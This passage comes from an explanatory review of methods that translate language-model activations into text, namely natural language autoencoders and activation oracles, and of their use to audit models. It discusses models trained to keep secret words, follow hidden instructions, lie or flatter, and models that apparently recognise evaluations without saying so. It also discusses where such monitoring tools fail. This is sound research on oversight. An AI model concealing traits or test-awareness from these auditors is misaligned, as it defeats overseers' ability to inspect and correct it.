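$F$ is a Fisher information matrix. It measures how sensitive the model's next prediction is to a small step in a given direction in activation space.

Now compare two errors of length 0.1. Both add $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the squared error, so the reconstruction score treats them as equal. The first lies in a direction where $F$ has the value 100, and the second in one where it has the value 0.01:

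$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0.1^2 \cdot 100 = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 \cdot 0.1^2 \cdot 0.01 = 0.00005.$$

If two next tokens were equally likely at first, a divergence of 0.5 means they are now at about 90% and 10%, while a divergence of 0.00005 means 50.5% and 49.5%. The approximation is rough at 0.5, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact value. So an explanation could describe nearly everything in the activation and miss the small component that determines whether the model outputs "12" or "7".

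*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) examines how different the two measures are in real models. It breaks the activations of seven language models into components and looks for small sets of components that can replace the full activation. Choosing components to rebuild the activation kept 73% of them and left out about 21% of the variance. Choosing them to preserve the model's predictions kept under 7% and left out about 96% of the variance (an FVE of 0.04), yet the models' accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

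So most of the variance in those activations had little to do with the next prediction. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 could in principle get its whole score from reconstructing that variance, though the experiment doesn't show that this happens. The components chosen for reconstruction also preserved the predictions, even slightly better, so good reconstruction was compatible with good prediction. But those components came from the real activation, whereas an NLA reconstructs the activation from text and can make errors in any direction.

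$F$ as defined here covers only the next token. A plan for the end of a line may barely affect the next word but decide the tenth, so capturing it would require including later predictions. Training on predictions instead of vectors, as *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does for small edits to activations, addresses the problem of size. It wouldn't by itself fix the wording, because relabelling doesn't change a score computed from the rebuilt activation, however the score weights the errors.

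### The verbalizer can do its own reasoning

Suppose the activation at the end of the pen prompt holds a 3, a 4 and the expectation of a total in dollars, and the target model recalls 12 as a memorised product in a later layer. The verbalizer can do arithmetic too, so it might write, "4 + 4 is 8, and another 4 makes 12." The arithmetic is correct, and a reader would naturally take it for the target model's working, even though the target model never computed an 8.

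Reconstruction training gives little protection against this. If activations of this kind never contain the running total, the reconstructor can learn to ignore the 8, and the invented step then has no effect on the reconstruction, like the coin flip. The verbalizer can also omit a step that the target took, because the reconstructor can do the calculation itself. If the original activation contained a 12, the reconstructor's own layers may produce it from "3 pens at 4 dollars each".

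A result from information theory seems to offer some reassurance. The verbalizer sees nothing of the target's run except the activation, so its text cannot carry more information about that run than the activation does. Denamganaï states this as

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h),$$

where $Y$ is any fact about the run, $Z$ is the explanation and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. One might conclude that a correct 12 in the text must have come from the activation. But a 3 and a 4 already determine their product. Writing 12 adds no information in this technical sense, although the verbalizer did the multiplication. As Denamganaï notes, the bound limits what a text contains, and a text may still make a fact easier to use than the activation did.

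Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying consequence of using a black box to read activations, but they think it may be limited. They compare the verbalizer with a simpler method, asking the target model afterward whether a transcript looked like a test. The model can then reread the whole transcript and combine clues that it hadn't combined while working. The verbalizer gets only one vector, not the transcript, so they speculate that it is less able to draw conclusions of its own.

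This seems right for conclusions that depend on clues scattered over a long text. It is less convincing for short arithmetic or familiar stories. If an activation encodes "script", "macros forbidden" and "flag set to true", a language model can produce a story about a programmer who wants to fool the grader from those details alone. The story may be correct, but the verbalizer could have supplied the motive from its general knowledge of such stories, and the reconstruction score wouldn't reveal that.

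Psychologists have found the same problem in people. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other one. Many didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Their reasons sounded much like those given for real choices, and the experimenters could tell the difference only because they had recorded the original choice. Researchers usually have no such record of the steps inside a language model and have to obtain one by intervening.

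### One activation is a snapshot

Even a verbalizer that read the activation perfectly and added nothing would describe only one layer at one position. If the activation comes from layer 40 of a 60-layer model, 20 layers of computation remain, and those layers may determine the decision.

Those layers can also use attention to fetch information from earlier tokens, so a single activation does not determine the rest of the computation, as Denamganaï points out. Two runs could have the same activation at the question mark and still produce different answers. In the pen example, the model might retrieve the 4 and the 3 from the tokens where they appear, and multiply them only in layer 50. A truthful explanation at layer 40 would then be "a total in dollars comes next". Anything it added about how the model reached 12 would be a prediction. Conversely, the model can complete a step at an earlier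 token, so that only the result reaches the position the NLA reads.

What an NLA reveals depends on the layer and token position the activation comes from. Bazzani and Mossing tested an NLA on versions of their target model trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "flag", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. It also revealed the word far more often at the start of the assistant's reply than anywhere else, so an auditor who sampled a few tokens from the middle of the reply could easily have missed it.

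Reading more activations helps only partly. Given the weights, the activations of a single layer at all positions so far determine everything the later layers will compute at those positions. But an NLA writes a separate text for each activation, and the reasoning may lie in how the later layers combine them. Even the version that reads 28 layers is rewarded for reconstructing only one of them, and Bazzani and Mossing note that it may therefore leave out useful information from the others if including it doesn't help reconstruct that layer.

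NLA explanations can omit information even when the activation is recorded late enough to contain it. Denamganaï tested whether activations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple probe could detect this in the activations of both models tested, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

### What favours truthful text all the same

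These arguments show only which explanations the loss permits. Among those, four features of the recipe make training more likely to produce ones that are true in the ordinary sense.

The loss is symmetric between truth and consistent falsehood, but the warm start gives true statements an initial advantage. In the toy case, if the verbalizer begins at 60% accuracy, the reconstructor's guess on reading "suspects a test" is $0.2a$. A true statement then has an error of $(0.8a)^2 = 0.64a^2$ and a false one $(1.2a)^2 = 1.44a^2$. Reinforcement learning favours the true one, so accuracy rises, the reconstructor relies on the sentence more, and the advantage of telling the truth grows. If the verbalizer begins at 40%, the same process drives it towards consistent falsehood. At exactly 50%, neither is favoured.

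The KL penalty then makes it costly to switch sides. If the warm-started verbalizer is right 80% of the time, a verbalizer that is right 20% of the time has the same reconstruction score but a divergence of

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 0.83$$

from where it began, for which it pays a penalty and gets nothing in return. Denamganaï's relabelling argument covers reconstruction scores only, and with this penalty added, the total objective does change when the words change their meaning.

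Both halves also begin as copies of the target model, so when the reconstructor processes the word "Texas", its layers already produce something like the target's representation of Texas. Ordinary English is therefore the easiest code to find, since a private code would have to be learned from scratch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the explanations' ordinary meaning.

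Finally, a length limit discourages sentences that don't help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, added the same sentence to every example in the warm start: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to end every explanation with it. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 12% of the run, the sentence had disappeared. They then had the teacher work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, where it should be harder to remove. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation wastes some of them.

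This is good evidence that training removes padding, but weaker evidence that it removes falsehood, because the Carthage sentence was useless as well as false. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor. When Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on false statements about the text, it reached nearly the same FVE as the normal one and kept making false statements.

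Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly where the target model would lie, because it is rewarded for encoding the activation as fully as possible and gains nothing by withholding what the target would hide. This removes one motive for false statements, which is a real advantage over questioning a model that may be deceptive. But the verbalizer can still make false statements without a motive, for example by guessing or by adding claims that the reconstruction reward does not constrain.

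Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected false claims to become rarer during training, as they should if the push towards truth were strong, but the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. So the four features are tendencies of training that other pressures can outweigh. The reconstruction loss does not require any of them, and more training does not necessarily strengthen them.

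They are also likely to be weakest for claims about reasoning. Much of what the teacher writes about the text in the warm-start examples will be right, so training on those claims starts above 50% accuracy. Its statements about the target model's thinking are guesses, which will often be correct when the model thinks what any reader of the text would expect. But an auditor is looking for cases where the model has a motive or takes a step that the text doesn't suggest. In those cases the teacher may well be wrong more often than right, and both reinforcement learning and the KL penalty would then help preserve the error.

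## How an explainer is trained on questions with known answers

The warm start of an NLA relies on a teacher's guesses about what the target model is thinking, and no later stage of training checks those guesses. A trainer can get more reliable answers by putting a fact in the prompt. If the prompt tells the target model to act like a pirate, the trainer knows the right answer to "What persona does the assistant have?" before recording any activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) turned this idea into a training method, and later question-answering explainers build on it.

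### Planting a fact and asking about it

A LatentQA prompt starts with an instruction that gives the assistant a trait, such as a pirate persona or a constraint. An ordinary user message follows, and sometimes the assistant's reply. Researchers run the target model on all of this text and record its activations. They may keep the activations over the instruction or only those over the later parts. Using only the later parts makes the task harder, because the word "pirate" may not occur there, and the explainer can find the trait only if attention has carried information about it forward from the instruction.

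Another language model, which can read the instruction, writes questions about the assistant together with their answers. The explainer receives the activations $H$ and a question $q$, and training raises the probability of the written answer $y$, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, q,\, H),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the explainer's weights. This is ordinary supervised training, with no reinforcement learning and no reconstructor. Pan and colleagues liken it to the way developers teach language models to answer questions about images.

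Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce one example from the dataset:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A request that the next response construct "a logical paradox that involves quantum mechanics" |
| Acknowledgement | The assistant agrees to do so |
| Ordinary message | "Is there any thought-provoking idea you'd like to discuss?" |
| Input to the explainer | Activations from this exchange, without its text |
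| Question | "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?" |
| Correct answer | By presenting logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics, which sparks curiosity and deeper inquiry |

The answer describes a paradox that the assistant hasn't yet presented when the exchange stops, so the model that wrote the answer must have inferred it from the instruction. The activations may well encode the coming paradox, but they can hardly encode the curiosity of a user who hasn't read it yet. The explainer is still trained to produce both parts of the answer.

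### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted an explainer that could answer any question about any activation, including kinds of question that were not in its training data. They kept the LatentQA questions and added two larger sets of exercises, bringing the total to about a million examples.

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the correct answer |
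|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | A model that can read the instruction |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this sentiment positive?" | Labels from seven existing text datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | What are the 10 tokens before this? | The source text |

In context prediction, the oracle gets 1 to 50 consecutive activations and has to write the tokens that come before or after them. For the activation at the end of the pen prompt, the correct preceding tokens might be "What do 3 pens cost". The task can use any text because it needs no human labels. Researchers call the version that predicts preceding tokens PastLens.

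The oracle's prompt names the layer that the activations come from and contains a placeholder token for each of them. In an early layer of the oracle, each activation $v_i$ is added to the vector $h_i$ at its placeholder:

$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

If $h_i$ has length 5 and the activation has length 200, the method scales the activation down to length 5 before adding it. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing $h_i$, as LatentQA does, but at this layer the vectors inside the oracle grew 100,000-fold during training. Training with the final method took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for a target with 8 billion parameters, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. The reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took 576 H100-hours.

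The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. The oracles themselves were trained only on activations from the original models, before they were altered. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The researchers asked each model for its word, recorded its activations as it declined, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, models follow an instruction hidden in encoded text without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best such method, but clever prompting of the model worked better than either.

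The remaining test on hidden traits used six models that had learned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the altered and the original model's activations, and an auditing agent wrote a hypothesis from the oracle's answers. The hypotheses averaged 2 points out of 5, the same as with a method designed for such differences. A score of 2 means the hypothesis named the field, such as risky finance, but did not mention that anything was wrong with the advice. This may be close to the best achievable score, because most of these models behaved normally outside their field.

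The Taboo result is good evidence for a content claim, namely that the activations carry the secret word. The word is not in the prompt and the oracle has no other source for it, so when the oracle answers "moon" correctly more often than chance, it must be getting the word from the activations. The result doesn't show how the model uses the word to compose a hint. An auditor who didn't know the secret would also have received a wrong answer almost four times out of five.

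More varied training helped. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. On one target, replacing part of the labeled data with context prediction also improved most scores, even though the total stayed at 400,000 examples. This is a little surprising because context prediction has the least to do with secrets. The improvement suggests that much of the skill is simply putting an activation into words.

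### What the labels are labels of

Every correct answer in the mixture is a fact about text: an instruction in the prompt, the sentiment of a review, or the neighbouring words. The "next" tokens come from web pages and recorded chats, so they show what somebody else wrote rather than what the target model would have written. No label records a step in the target's processing. For example, the correct answer to each question about the pen prompt is the same whether the target recalls 3 × 4 or adds 4 + 4 + 4. Trainers can get labels about the target's reasoning by measuring the effects of interventions, which a later section covers.

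The labels also don't guarantee that the activation contains the answer. The ICLR conference abstract of *LatentQA* accurately calls the data "pseudo-labeled". Suppose an activation shows only that a price is under 10 dollars, and that in 40% of such training prompts the price is 4 dollars. The loss above is lowest when the explainer gives "4 dollars" a probability of 40%. It will then answer "4 dollars" in 40% of samples, in the same assured tone it uses when it has read the price from the activation. So supervised training on questions whose answers aren't in the activation teaches the explainer to guess fluently. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle frequently gives an answer even when its confidence is low, because it never learned to express uncertainty.

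The oracle's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, and repeated sampling can reveal it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples was the best calibrated. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, used ten samples and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy on Taboo rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, so it also removed most of the correct answers. Measuring agreement also can't detect a guess that the oracle makes every time.

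What the labels leave out also affects what an oracle learns to report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested oracles trained on activations from the secret-keeping models themselves. These did worse than oracles trained on the original model. For models that give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had the information but failed to report it. It probably learned to disregard the secret because the secret was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question. This is a problem for auditors, who may have no clean version of a suspect model to train on.

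Training meant to make explainers more truthful can use the same kind of label. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains explainers to invent less. A language model writes one question about the gist of a short source text and one about a detail, and the training favours explanations from which another model can answer them. This should reduce false statements about the text, but it does not directly train explainers to be right about what the target model does with the text.

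### Text inversion and borrowed knowledge

An explainer that has learned to recover text from activations can answer many questions without extracting anything else from them. It roughly reconstructs the target model's input, then answers as any language model would. This is called text inversion. Context prediction, which supplies 60% of an oracle's training examples, trains this skill. In the pen example, an oracle might recover "3 pens, 4 dollars each" and reply that the model is multiplying, whether or not it is.

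In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues looked for this in the released oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. They performed at or near chance on three tasks where recovering nearby text doesn't help. The first was to predict the result of a calculation. The second was to distinguish honest reasoning from reasoning in which the target model had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The third was to identify what the target model was confused about when a logic puzzle lacked a key fact.

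The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from near the point the oracles were reading. The oracles did detect when researchers had slightly altered a model's activations, before the change showed in its output.

An explainer can take a second shortcut by answering from its own knowledge. When the oracles were asked about topics that Chinese models censor, they relied mainly on what they already knew, since they are copies of the same models. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such knowledge from what the activations supply. They define privileged information as what one can learn by inspecting a model's internal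 state but not from its input or by prompting it. They tested explainers trained on LatentQA and Patchscopes, an older method that inserts an activation into a copy of a model that has not been trained to explain activations.

The first experiment used a benchmark from earlier work that asks for facts related to something in the prompt, such as the currency of a country. The LatentQA explainer for Llama 3.1 scored 0.64 on average. Llama 3.1 also scored 0.64 when given the prompt as plain text, without activations. For a second model, the explainer scored 0.61, while the model given plain text scored 0.68. So a good score on this benchmark can't show that an explainer reveals anything beyond the input.

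They then tested text inversion directly by training one model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and having an ordinary language model answer the questions from this imperfect reconstruction. This method also averages about 0.64 across the six categories. The experiment shows that the LatentQA explainer could reach its score this way alone, though it doesn't prove that the explainer works this way internally.

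For a harder test, the researchers invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and trained only the target model on their biographies. When the names fit the stereotypes of their countries, the explainer got the country right 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled among the names, accuracy fell to 3%. The explainer's answers matched the unshuffled attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was evidently recovering a name and inferring stereotypical attributes from it. With invented names and invented attributes, accuracy was zero.

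In the reverse experiment, the explainer had learned the invented biographies and the target hadn't. An explainer that reported only information from the target should have failed, but accuracy ranged from 12% for countries to 45% for foods. The lower figures are weak evidence, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and an explainer that had learned the list could get around 10% by guessing. The higher figures suggest that the explainer read a name from the activations and added biographical details it had learned in its own training.

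The explainer isn't always the reason for failure on the biographies. When Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test, their altered models answered over 80% of open questions about the people but fell almost to chance on yes-or-no versions. Such brittle knowledge may not be readable from the activations. On a related dataset, even linear probes reached only about 25%. On the rebuilt test, the full oracles for the open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for untrained ones, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. Since a shuffled name gives no clue to the attributes, the gain over the untrained oracles suggests that a little privileged information gets through.

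Anthropic's summary of *Activation Oracles* warns that oracles, like verbalizers, can do their own reasoning. If the target model represents several clues to a user's nationality but has not inferred it, an oracle may combine the clues and answer that the user is Irish. That answer would be marked correct if it were graded against the user's actual nationality.

### Questions about what the model has not yet written

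Bauer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA dataset. They argue that its answers are often hard to retrieve from activations, which encourages guessing, and that its questions concern details of a prompt instead of the model's own reasoning. Their replacement starts from a chain of thought the target model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits it in two and writes a question about the second part, and the oracle receives activations from only the first part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text, which guards against text inversion, but plausibly answerable from its activations.

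A target model might start a geometry problem with coordinates and later switch to similar triangles. The oracle reads activations from before the switch and must predict which method comes next. The label depends on what the target model did, so this training signal is closer to the model's reasoning than a planted persona is. But the label doesn't show that the switch was already under way at that point. Sonnet reads the text to judge what is plausibly answerable, much as the NLA's teacher does.

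Bauer and colleagues also took the context-prediction texts from the target's own output, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. They tested these changes on AObench, a set of tests they based largely on the criticisms made by Jakkli and colleagues.

| Measure (higher is better) | Original recipe | Full new recipe |
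|---|---|---|
| Overall score, adjusted for chance | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Specific answers, adjusted for chance | 0.076 | 0.205 |

The new questions produced the largest single gain, from 0.244 to 0.310 overall. Bauer and colleagues still call the improvement in capability marginal and say the oracles have mainly become easier to use. The oracles still hallucinate frequently. The abstract of the ICML conference version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* is less positive about using several layers, reporting lower training loss but no substantial improvement on later tests.

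They also dispute some of the earlier near-chance results. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% when the target is flattering the user and 10% when it isn't. It answers "No" both times and is right half the time, yet its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. The AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On one test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, so its probabilities contained information that its answers didn't. An auditor who reads only the "No" doesn't benefit from that information, and the AUC by itself doesn't show whether it came from recovered text.

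The number of activations an oracle reads also matters. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it scored higher than the target model did when answering the same question from the full text. This is some evidence that activations add something beyond the text, but the oracle had been trained to answer questions about activations and the target model had not.

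A fairer comparison would train a second model on the same questions but give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues did this once, early on, and the second model performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held across tasks, an oracle would offer no advantage for monitoring a model whose transcript we can read, though it could still help show which information a particular activation contains.

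Other attempts failed more clearly. An oracle trained on narrow tasks about chains of thought consistently matched simple linear probes but never significantly beat them. Training on a judge model's preferences was unstable and often produced repetitive output. Reinforcement learning with a rubric improved some scores and lowered others. In the last two cases, the judge had trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

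### Turning an NLA into an oracle

An NLA's verbalizer already turns activations into text, so it might be a good starting point for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned four training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6's verbalizer on the LatentQA questions. For comparison, they trained other copies of Opus 4.6 on between 16,000 and 3 million PastLens examples, then on the same questions. They trained one more copy on the questions without first training it to read activations.

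Every oracle that started as a verbalizer beat the copy that had no prior practice. But more reconstruction training did not consistently help, and the verbalizer taken right after its warm start, before any reinforcement learning, sometimes made a better oracle than later versions. PastLens was often competitive, and it is simpler and takes less compute. However, on a test about hints in the prompt, the models trained on 2 or 3 million PastLens exercises repeated the preceding text instead of answering the question.

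One possible explanation is that the warm start teaches most of the general skill, and reinforcement learning then refines a style of writing that is more useful for reconstruction than for answering questions. Another is that LatentQA is too poor a dataset to show the difference. Bauer and colleagues favour using better questions, and expect NLAs to become the better starting point eventually. They suggest drawing the questions from topics that recur in many NLA explanations of the same activation. This would supply many labels, but any error the NLA makes consistently would be labelled as a correct answer.

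The comparison is also noisy. When the researchers reworded a question, scores moved by about 10% in either direction, so smaller differences between versions mean little. In one example, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which already suggests a motive.

### What a question gives away

An auditor can ask an oracle about the property they care about instead of hoping that a general description will mention it. But the oracle can also infer from the question what sort of answer would be plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about making the brand name "C4YOURSELF" memorable. They find such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the oracle can fit them to the question.

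The trade shows up in a small calculation. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds that an activation encodes something by

$$\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{encoded})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{not encoded})}.$$

Suppose an auditor asks the oracle whether the target model thinks the user is Russian. The oracle answers yes for 90% of activations that encode this idea and, because the question suggests it, for 30% of those that don't. An NLA, which isn't given a question, mentions Russia for 20% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. These figures are invented, but the pattern is what one would expect. A yes from the oracle multiplies the odds that an activation encodes the idea by 3, and a mention by the NLA multiplies them by 40. If 1% of activations encode the idea, a yes raises the probability to about 3%, and a mention raises it to about 29%.

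A negative result, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the oracle. A no from the oracle divides the odds by 7, because its answer is no for 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. If the NLA doesn't mention Russia, the odds hardly change, because it leaves the idea out 80% of the time even when it is there. An oracle is therefore better for checking a suspicion and an NLA for forming one. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of the right question to ask in a case where Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian.

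The NLA's advantage shrinks if the examples in its warm start have already taught it to mention such ideas unprompted.

Auditors can estimate how often an oracle answers yes without good reason by asking it the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, or with no activations at all, a control that Jakkli and colleagues want to make standard. Cases where the correct answer is no are easy to construct for a planted persona or a Russian user. They are much harder to find for a hidden motive, because the model may have had that motive even while reading an innocent-looking prompt.

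## What reconstruction-trained explanations do reveal

Unlike training on questions with known answers, training by reconstruction needs no labelled answers, so nobody has to know in advance what to look for. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other foreign languages. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations of one such transcript, they found references to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

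The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data. The activations evidently encoded a guess about the user's native language, because the verbalizer could hardly have copied that idea from the English prompt. The faulty data make it likely that the model also used this guess, but the explanations alone would not have shown that.

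### Scores that rise with reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether explanations become more informative as the FVE rises. They built five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Scores on all five tests improved during training for NLAs of three Claude models.

Some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already supplied nearly all of that ability. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test is noisy. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. FVE therefore seems better for tracking one training run than for comparing explainers of different models.

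The researchers note that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all five tests. A verbalizer could therefore score well by text inversion. On the scale from "the text mentions X" to "X leads to Y by these steps", the tests are good evidence for the lowest claim but only weak evidence that the activation encodes what the explanation adds. Sparse autoencoders give some further support for encoding, since their features largely agree with the explanations, though the explanations are often more specific than any feature.

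### One prompt, three secrets

A better test of encoding keeps the text the same and changes the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with the Taboo setup, in which a model hints at a secret word but never states it. They used three altered versions of each of four open models, one hiding "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". To read the activations, they used the verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for the original models, without further training.

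The three versions of each model received identical prompts, which contained none of the secret words. On these prompts, explanations named the version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the model, and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. For example, at one token of the question "What is the secret word in this text?", the explanation for one version of Gemma-3-12B mentioned trivia about the moon, while the explanations for the other two mentioned word associations for "ship" and vocabulary about snow and ice.

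Text inversion can't explain this, because the text is the same, and neither can the verbalizer's own knowledge, because nobody had trained it on the secrets. The verbalizer must be reading the word from the activations. The result also provides measured values for the odds calculation in the previous section. For Qwen2.5-7B, an explanation that names one of the three words multiplies the odds that the model is hiding that word by at least 4. For the other three models, the factor is 50 or more.

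In Llama-3.3-70B, explanations named the secret word more often while the model was reading the user's message (21% of positions) than while it was replying (15%), so the word was encoded before the model had written any hint. But an auditor who didn't know about the secret might still have overlooked it, because the explanation for the moon version described a quiz about a celestial body and didn't indicate that the model was concealing anything. The experiment shows that the model encodes the word, but not how it gets from "moon" to a hint.

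### Where in a transcript to look

Explaining every token takes a lot of compute, so what an auditor finds depends on which positions they read. Torrielli and colleagues explained all 4.7 million positions in four collections of transcripts. A judge model then marked whether each explanation was relevant to what an auditor would be looking for.

They compared ways of choosing positions in advance. The best simple method was a small classifier whose only inputs were how far along the conversation a token is and whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message, the reply or the formatting between them. In 12 of 14 combinations of model and collection, it ranked positions better than any of thirteen quantities computed from inside the model, such as its uncertainty about the next token. The last column below shows how often reading the top 5% of positions turned up at least one relevant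 explanation, relative to reading them all.

| Collection | What the auditor looks for | Positions with a relevant explanation | Success from 5% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | Instructions hidden in the input | 13–25% | 99.5% |
| Taboo | The secret word | 16–30% | 95.8% |
| Tensor Trust | Attempts to hijack the model | 68–86% | 100% |
| Liars' Bench | Lying | 1–2% | 81.3% |

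Choosing the same number of positions at random achieved 76% on OpenPromptInjection and 59% on Taboo, so choosing well makes a large difference. The transcripts were short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5% of positions means roughly 4 to 13 explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust a claim more when it recurs at several positions, but checking for this requires generating more explanations. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant explanations instead of one, success on Taboo fell from 96% to 57%.

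The judge saw only the explanation, so "relevant" means on topic, not necessarily true. On Tensor Trust, explanations of a model obeying its legitimate instructions to protect an access code also counted, and relevant explanations were rarer in transcripts where the attack succeeded. On Liars' Bench, two-thirds of the relevant explanations for Llama-3.3-70B came from system messages, and most came from transcripts in which the system message told the model to lie. When an explanation from one of these system messages mentions lying, it may only be describing the instruction. Outside the Taboo models, the study therefore mostly shows where explanations mention a topic.

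### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Researchers know a Taboo model's secret word, but not whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made this belief more or less likely and looked for changes in the explanations. For each transcript, they explained 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's response. They counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader model found a reference to a test in at least one explanation.

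This rule is very sensitive. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts. In practice it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion.

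The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared the evaluations with transcripts from real users and coding sessions, where measured awareness was low.
- **Steering.** They computed the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model is being tested and for a matched control, and added or subtracted it at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
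- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts both change the text. A verbalizer that recovered the text and recognized a benchmark would produce the same pattern, and some explanations name the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". Steering partly avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. But it adds a representation of being tested directly to the activations the verbalizer reads, so it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect such a representation when it is present.

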